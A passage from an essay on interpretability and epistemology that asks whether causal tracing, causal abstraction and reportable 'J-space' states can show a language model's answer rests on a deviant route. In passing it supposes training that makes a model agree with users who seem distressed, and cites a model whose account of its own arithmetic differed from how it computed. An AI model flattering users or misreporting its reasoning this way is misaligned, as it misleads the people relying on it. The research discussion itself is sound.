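- **Copy the whole state too.** Tanyel and Ayvaz advise researchers to report a learned effect as a multiple of the effect of the whole state, measured alone or together with another region, whichever is larger. If the whole state has no clear effect, the learned effect isn't evidence that the model uses that place. This check can miss two real routes that cancel each other out.
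- **Remove the disconnected part of the direction.** A direction that then loses most of its effect, like the one in GPT-2's MLP, is suspect.
- **Search the residual stream.** Makelov and colleagues prefer it to MLPs because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it. They also recommend finding out which components write to a direction and which read from it.
- **Test on new examples.** Wu and colleagues say that researchers should learn a direction from many examples and test it on others.
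- **Freeze the attention weights.** This shows whether a patch works by changing where the model attends.
- **Keep later neurons within their normal ranges.** An effect that disappears depended on abnormal activity.
- **Train interventions to stay close to normal activity.** Grant and colleagues reduced divergence in this way without making DAS less accurate in a model with 7 billion parameters. A similar penalty in GPT-2 cut the share of DAS's successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent, according to Liu and Chen.

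Most of these checks guard against false discoveries but don't reveal routes hidden by backup behaviour. To find those routes, researchers can insert a signal as well as remove it, or use path patching to keep the backup from responding.

### Deviant routes that the model never uses

Both kinds of error matter for claims about deviance. Suppose we hold a model's "afraid" vector at its value for a safe dose of Tylenol, and the model still calls 8,000 mg dangerous. Even so, the vector may have carried the evidence in the original run, with a backup route taking over once we intervened.

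The opposite error could make a sound answer look deviant. Suppose the third unit in Makelov and colleagues' network records cracks in a bridge, and the first is an alarm unit that responds to both cracks and frightening words. The second unit is dormant as before, and the network classifies a bridge as unsafe if its output is above 0.5. The alarm unit doesn't affect the output, so the network's answers depend only on the cracks.

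When a researcher patches along the combined direction, the patch switches on the dormant unit, and that unit raises the output. Patching from a report of cracks into a neutral report therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, which makes it seem that the alarm carried the evidence. To check whether the alarm does so regardless of what the evidence is about, the researcher patches from a report that mentions a massacre but no cracks. The dormant unit again raises the output from 0 to 1, and this seems to confirm that the route is deviant.

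Running the network on the report about the massacre, without any patch, would expose the mistake. The network outputs 0, so the frightening word has no effect on the answer. Changing only the input can't activate a pathway that no input activates, so this kind of experiment is a useful check on any claim that an internal state carries evidence by a deviant route. A correctly traced route may or may not be deviant, but a route that carried nothing in the original run can't be a deviant chain from the evidence to the answer.

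## Can findings about mechanisms show that a route is deviant?

Researchers who know which internal states carried the evidence to the answer, and who have ruled out backup routes and dormant pathways, could still disagree about whether the route is deviant. We know everything about Network B's mechanism because we wrote its equations, yet the accounts of basing still imply different verdicts on it. Applying each account requires some information beyond the mechanism.

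### Which variables should describe the network?

The direct-cause account needs a set of variables, and studying the network might reveal the right ones. One method for finding them is causal abstraction, in which researchers propose a simple causal model, called an algorithm, and match its variables to states of the network. The match is good if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network.

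Suppose a hall light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up, a function logicians call XOR. One algorithm checks whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and turns the light on if at least one is up but not both. Another checks whether only the left switch is up and whether only the right switch is, and turns the light on if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same result, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses. But suppose both switches are up, and we change the network's state so that it registers "not both". If the network follows the first algorithm, it should now turn the light on. We have no reason to expect this if it follows the second, which has no variable for "both".

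But several algorithms can pass such tests for the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They compared it with two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways of matching neurons to variables, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that still computed XOR with everything else removed. On average, the units in a circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

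The number of circuits may exaggerate the problem, because the intact network may not rely on every circuit that can compute XOR on its own. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that intervened on the network's states. The number of explanations rose with the size of the network, though it fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once. They accept that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

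Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about translating a network's states into an algorithm's variables. If the translation can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof's main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer has some state that would produce each possible output. The proof shows that a translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

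In practice, researchers can sometimes find such a translation. Sutter and colleagues studied the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. They tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. With complicated translations, the algorithm perfectly matched language models of several sizes on held-out test examples before the models had any training, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

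Linear translations, which can only pick out directions in the activations, gave a near-perfect match only in a fully trained model. Allowing only linear translations therefore excludes the trivial matches, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Without this assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide when a translation is too complicated. Still, we presumably learn more about a network from a match that needs only a simple translation, and in the largest model tested, simpler translations began to work as training went on.

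Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single correct description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. A neuron's firing is a single event in one explanation and the result of ion channels opening and closing in another, and neither is more real. On this view, researchers should choose the description that suits their purpose. This is a good answer to the worry that some neural event always comes between a pain and a belief, because descriptions with and without that event differ only in detail. It is less helpful with the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed.

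But for questions about deviance, the description may not need to be unique. Suppose one description of a model says that cracks affect its verdict on a bridge through a variable for structural damage, and another says they do so through a variable for alarm. We can test these descriptions because they make different predictions about how a report of a massacre would affect the verdict. If several descriptions pass every test but all imply that a massacre would have the same effect as cracks, it doesn't matter for this purpose which we choose. McCain has a problem when the remaining descriptions differ on what lies between the evidence and the answer. His rule is to include states that can justify or defeat a belief, which doesn't help us choose if the descriptions also differ on which such states the network has.

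### Which conditions are normal?

An ability shows itself across many cases, so applying the ability account requires knowing how the same route behaves on other inputs. A trace of one run can't show this, however detailed it is. Williams and colleagues recommend combining work on mechanisms with behavioural studies that map a model's responses to unusual cases and its patterns of failure.

Researchers must also decide which inputs count as normal, because Turri's definition for systems refers to what they can do in a *normal* environment. Network B's alarm unit is an excellent detector of cracks if the network's inputs are all engineers' reports, which never mention massacres, but a poor one if they are newspaper articles.

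Turri says that in judging an example, we can assume things are normal unless the story specifies otherwise. This works for people and coffee machines because we have a rough idea of what is normal for them. What is normal for a chatbot is less clear. Its normal environment might be the text it learned from or the questions people now ask it, and a route that is reliable in one may be unreliable in the other. Nothing inside the network determines which environment counts as normal.

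### What did training select the route for?

On Jewell's account, whether a process amounts to believing for a reason depends on its function, so we need to know how the route came to exist. In the simplest form of training, each step adjusts the weights $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $L$ measures the model's error on some examples, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If an alarm unit developed because its response to cracks reduced the error, we can say that training selected it for detecting cracks. Ye mentions a similar case from biology, in which hearts persisted through evolution partly because they circulate blood. The comparison is imperfect because evolution works on a population of rivals, whereas training adjusts a single network. But in both cases, a part's effects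 help explain why it is there.

Researchers have an advantage over biologists here because they can rerun a network's training. They could train one copy of the network on reports without cracks and another on reports without frightening words. If the alarm unit developed only in the second copy, whose training reports still included cracks, that would be good evidence that training had selected the unit for its response to cracks. Retraining a large language model this way would be very expensive, but developers can save versions of a model during training and examine when a route appeared.

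Even a complete history may leave a route's function unclear. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour. Most of this improvement disappeared when they removed the internal representations of concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" that the training had introduced.

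Training selected these representations for their effect on what the model says when interrupted, so their effect on its other behaviour looks like a by-product. But Gurnee and colleagues chose this training method to improve that other behaviour, so selection and design suggest different functions for the representations. Training never rewarded the effect on other behaviour, but that alone doesn't seem to make the effect deviant, since people can also learn to state a principle before it influences what they do.

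### Could training be the structuring cause?

For the taking account to apply, something in the model must represent the evidence as supporting the answer and govern whether the evidence affects the answer. Ye identifies this as the structuring cause. Training itself might seem able to play this role, since it sets up the model so that cracks produce the answer "unsafe".

Training can't be the structuring cause that Ye requires, because that cause must be the thinker's own belief about support, and training is not a state of the model. If training counted, every route that a model had learned would pass the test, including the one through Network B's alarm unit. Suppose a teacher convinces a student that cracks make bridges dangerous. The teaching is one of the structuring causes of the student's later conclusions about bridges, but Ye's test depends on the belief it produced, which is how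 the student takes the evidence. Similarly, training may produce a state that amounts to taking cracks to be a sign of danger, or it may connect cracks to the answer without producing any such state.

We could look for this state by changing what the evidence supports, for example by telling the model that the cracks are in a decorative panel that carries no load. If the cracks no longer affect its answer, we can identify the internal state that changed and copy it into a run where the model is told about the cracks but not the panel. Suppose the cracks then lose their effect in that run too, but copying the state into a run without cracks changes nothing. This would suggest that the state controls how the cracks affect the answer. If it were a separate reason to think the bridge is safe, we would expect it to have some effect even without cracks.

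Finding such a state would satisfy Ye's definition if the state counts as a belief. But it would not rule out a case like the man at the party, whose belief about heat and sweat made him panic.

### Are reportable states a sign of the model's own reasoning?

A different approach is to ask whether the route passes through states that the model can report and reason with. We might then count it as the model's own reasoning, and treat other routes as things that merely happen inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues offer a way to identify such states. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

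$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$J_\ell$ is the effect that a small change to the activations at one position, $t$, has on the final layer at that position and later ones, $t'$, averaged over positions in a thousand texts. From it, they obtain a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, which tends to make the model produce that token now or later. They define the J-space as the set of states that combine only a few of these directions. They compare it to the global workspace, a hypothesised hub in the brain that makes information widely available for report and reasoning.

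In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time.

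They then represented these unspoken steps by a different method and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28 percent of trials, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers kept the concept's J-space directions at their original values.

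These results are good evidence that the content of the intermediate step matters. Merely disrupting the model would not have made it give the correct number of legs for an ant. But a competent route need not depend on the J-space in this way. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that contained a French sentence. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model say that the passage was in French, but it still correctly answered that the passage switched languages partway through. The French sentence was good evidence for this answer, and the answer didn't depend on the J-space's label for the language. (It might have depended on other reportable states, since the method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.) Similarly, Turri's shepherd probably can't say much about the sky except that it looks *that* way, but this look is still his reason for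 expecting a storm.

Passing through the J-space isn't sufficient for basing either. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the J-space during safety tests. If a dose of Tylenol activated "panic", and "panic" made the model call the dose dangerous no matter what had activated it, the route would be deviant even though the model could report the panic.

A model may also be able to report a state without being able to identify it as its reason. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite earlier research in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had reached the result. Anyone who agrees with Moore that people must be able to become aware of their reasons would therefore need further evidence about the model's reports.

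### The argument from standards

One might argue that no discovery about a mechanism could ever show that a route is deviant:

1. A route is deviant only if it fails to meet a standard for how reasons should produce beliefs.
2. Findings about a mechanism tell us only which states cause which others.
3. Facts about which states cause which others don't imply that anything fails to meet a standard.
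4. Therefore, findings about a mechanism can't by themselves show that a route is deviant.

Turri gives some support to the first premise when he says that deviance arises only where we can evaluate a performance. Ye's claim that nothing about a stream of brain activity by itself makes it a glitch suggests a similar conclusion.

One could reply that biologists often identify malfunctions. A cardiologist who sees blood flowing backwards through a heart valve can conclude that the valve is faulty, because she knows that its function is to prevent this. That function may itself be a fact about how hearts evolved. Similarly, researchers could combine a traced route with its training history to judge whether the route is malfunctioning. They already talk about functions to some extent. As Williams and colleagues explain, a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information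 about something. Saying that a unit represents cracks therefore implies that it can misrepresent them, which goes beyond saying what activates it.

This reply shows that facts about mechanisms can help to establish that something has gone wrong, but a route can be deviant without any malfunction. Nothing malfunctions when Plantinga sees Sylvia and spills his tea. Suppose that raters prefer a model to agree with users who seem distressed, and that training therefore produces a route from distress to agreement. This route does what training selected it for. But if a user's exposure to asbestos makes the model agree with them only by making them seem distressed, the route is still deviant. The relevant function would have to be something like Jewell's, making beliefs sensitive to reasons, and training doesn't always select for that.

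The argument from standards also has a weakness, because the juror who trusts her coin fails to meet a standard for believing well, yet the coin is still her basis. Deviance must therefore be a more specific failure, and it may not be a failure to meet a standard at all. McCain's general definition of basing mentions only causes, although his rule for choosing variables does appeal to justification. If basing is a particular kind of causal relation and we know which kind, findings about mechanisms could show whether a route belongs to it. In the same way, a chemist can test whether a sample is an acid but can't learn from the test what "acid" means.

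The argument is right that studying mechanisms won't tell us which account of basing to accept. People can accept every detail of the story about how Carlos's brain lesion works and still disagree about whether he believes for reasons. But if we adopt an account and agree on what counts as evidence for what, such as that a massacre has no bearing on the strength of a bridge, experiments can answer many of the remaining questions.

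### Diagnosing one answer

Suppose a language model reads an inspection report describing a long crack in one of a bridge's main girders. When asked whether the bridge might collapse, it gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent. Researchers trace a route from the words about the crack, through an alarm state, to the answer. They then run five tests, with the following hypothetical results.

| Change | Probability of "yes" |
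|---|---|
| Replace the crack with "no defects found" | 10% |
| Keep the crack, but hold the alarm state at its value from the run without defects | 15% |
| Replace the crack with a fatal fight on the bridge | 85% |
| Replace the crack with an equally serious defect, described in dull technical terms | 20% |
| Say that the crack is in a decorative panel that carries no load | 88% |

Removing the crack makes the probability fall sharply, so the crack has an effect. If the probability had stayed at 90 percent, and no backup route had taken over, the crack would have had no effect and the question of deviance would not arise.

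**Holding the alarm state fixed** shows that nearly all of the crack's effect depends on that state. If the probability had stayed close to 90 percent, again without a backup, the crack would have been affecting the answer by another route, and the researchers would need to examine that route instead.

When the fight is substituted for the crack, it raises the model's probability of a collapse almost as much as the crack does, even though a fight has no bearing on whether a bridge will collapse. This is the strongest evidence of deviance, provided the researchers check that the fight works through the same alarm state. If the probability with the fight had been only 10 percent, the alarm state would look more like a summary of the damage.

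The model largely misses a serious defect that doesn't sound frightening. This supports the idea that it responds to how alarming a problem sounds rather than how much damage the problem could do. It could also mean that the model doesn't understand the technical terms, so the researchers should ask it to explain them. If it can, a lack of understanding is less likely to be the reason.

The model gives almost the same answer when the crack is moved to a panel, where it no longer supports that answer. If the probability had dropped to 10 percent, this would have suggested that some state representing what the crack supports was controlling the crack's effect.

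These results make a strong case that the route is deviant, but the accounts would not all agree.

| Account | Verdict on these results | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Deviant if the alarm state is a separate variable | Finding that the state registers damage and could itself count as the evidence |
| Manifested ability | The crack is the basis on Turri's definition, but not on narrower ones | For Turri, finding that the link was a random fault. For the narrower versions, finding that the fight has no effect |
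| Function | Undecided without the training history | Finding out what training selected the alarm state for |
| Taking | Deviant | Finding that the crack has its effect because the model takes it to support the answer |

The researchers could retrain the model to determine what the function account implies about this case. Suppose the alarm state still develops when they remove frightening stories from the training data, but not when they remove reports of structural damage. They could then say that its function is to detect damage and that it misfires on the fight. If it develops only when raters reward cautious replies to upsetting messages, its function is probably to produce caution, and the crack would not be the basis for the answer.

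The accounts would disagree further if moving the crack to a panel had lowered the probability to 10 percent but the fight had still raised it to 85. Ye's definition might then count the crack as the basis, because the crack would trigger the alarm only when the model took it to support the answer. But the fight would show that the alarm produces the same answer when there is no evidence for it. Finding the word "crack" in the J-space would not resolve this disagreement, since the crack might affect the answer only by raising the alarm.

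The case would be much easier to judge if the fight and the crack in the panel had both left the probability at 10 percent, and the dull defect had raised it to 90. The alarm state would then track the condition of the bridge, despite its name, and there would be little reason to deny that the answer was based on the crack.
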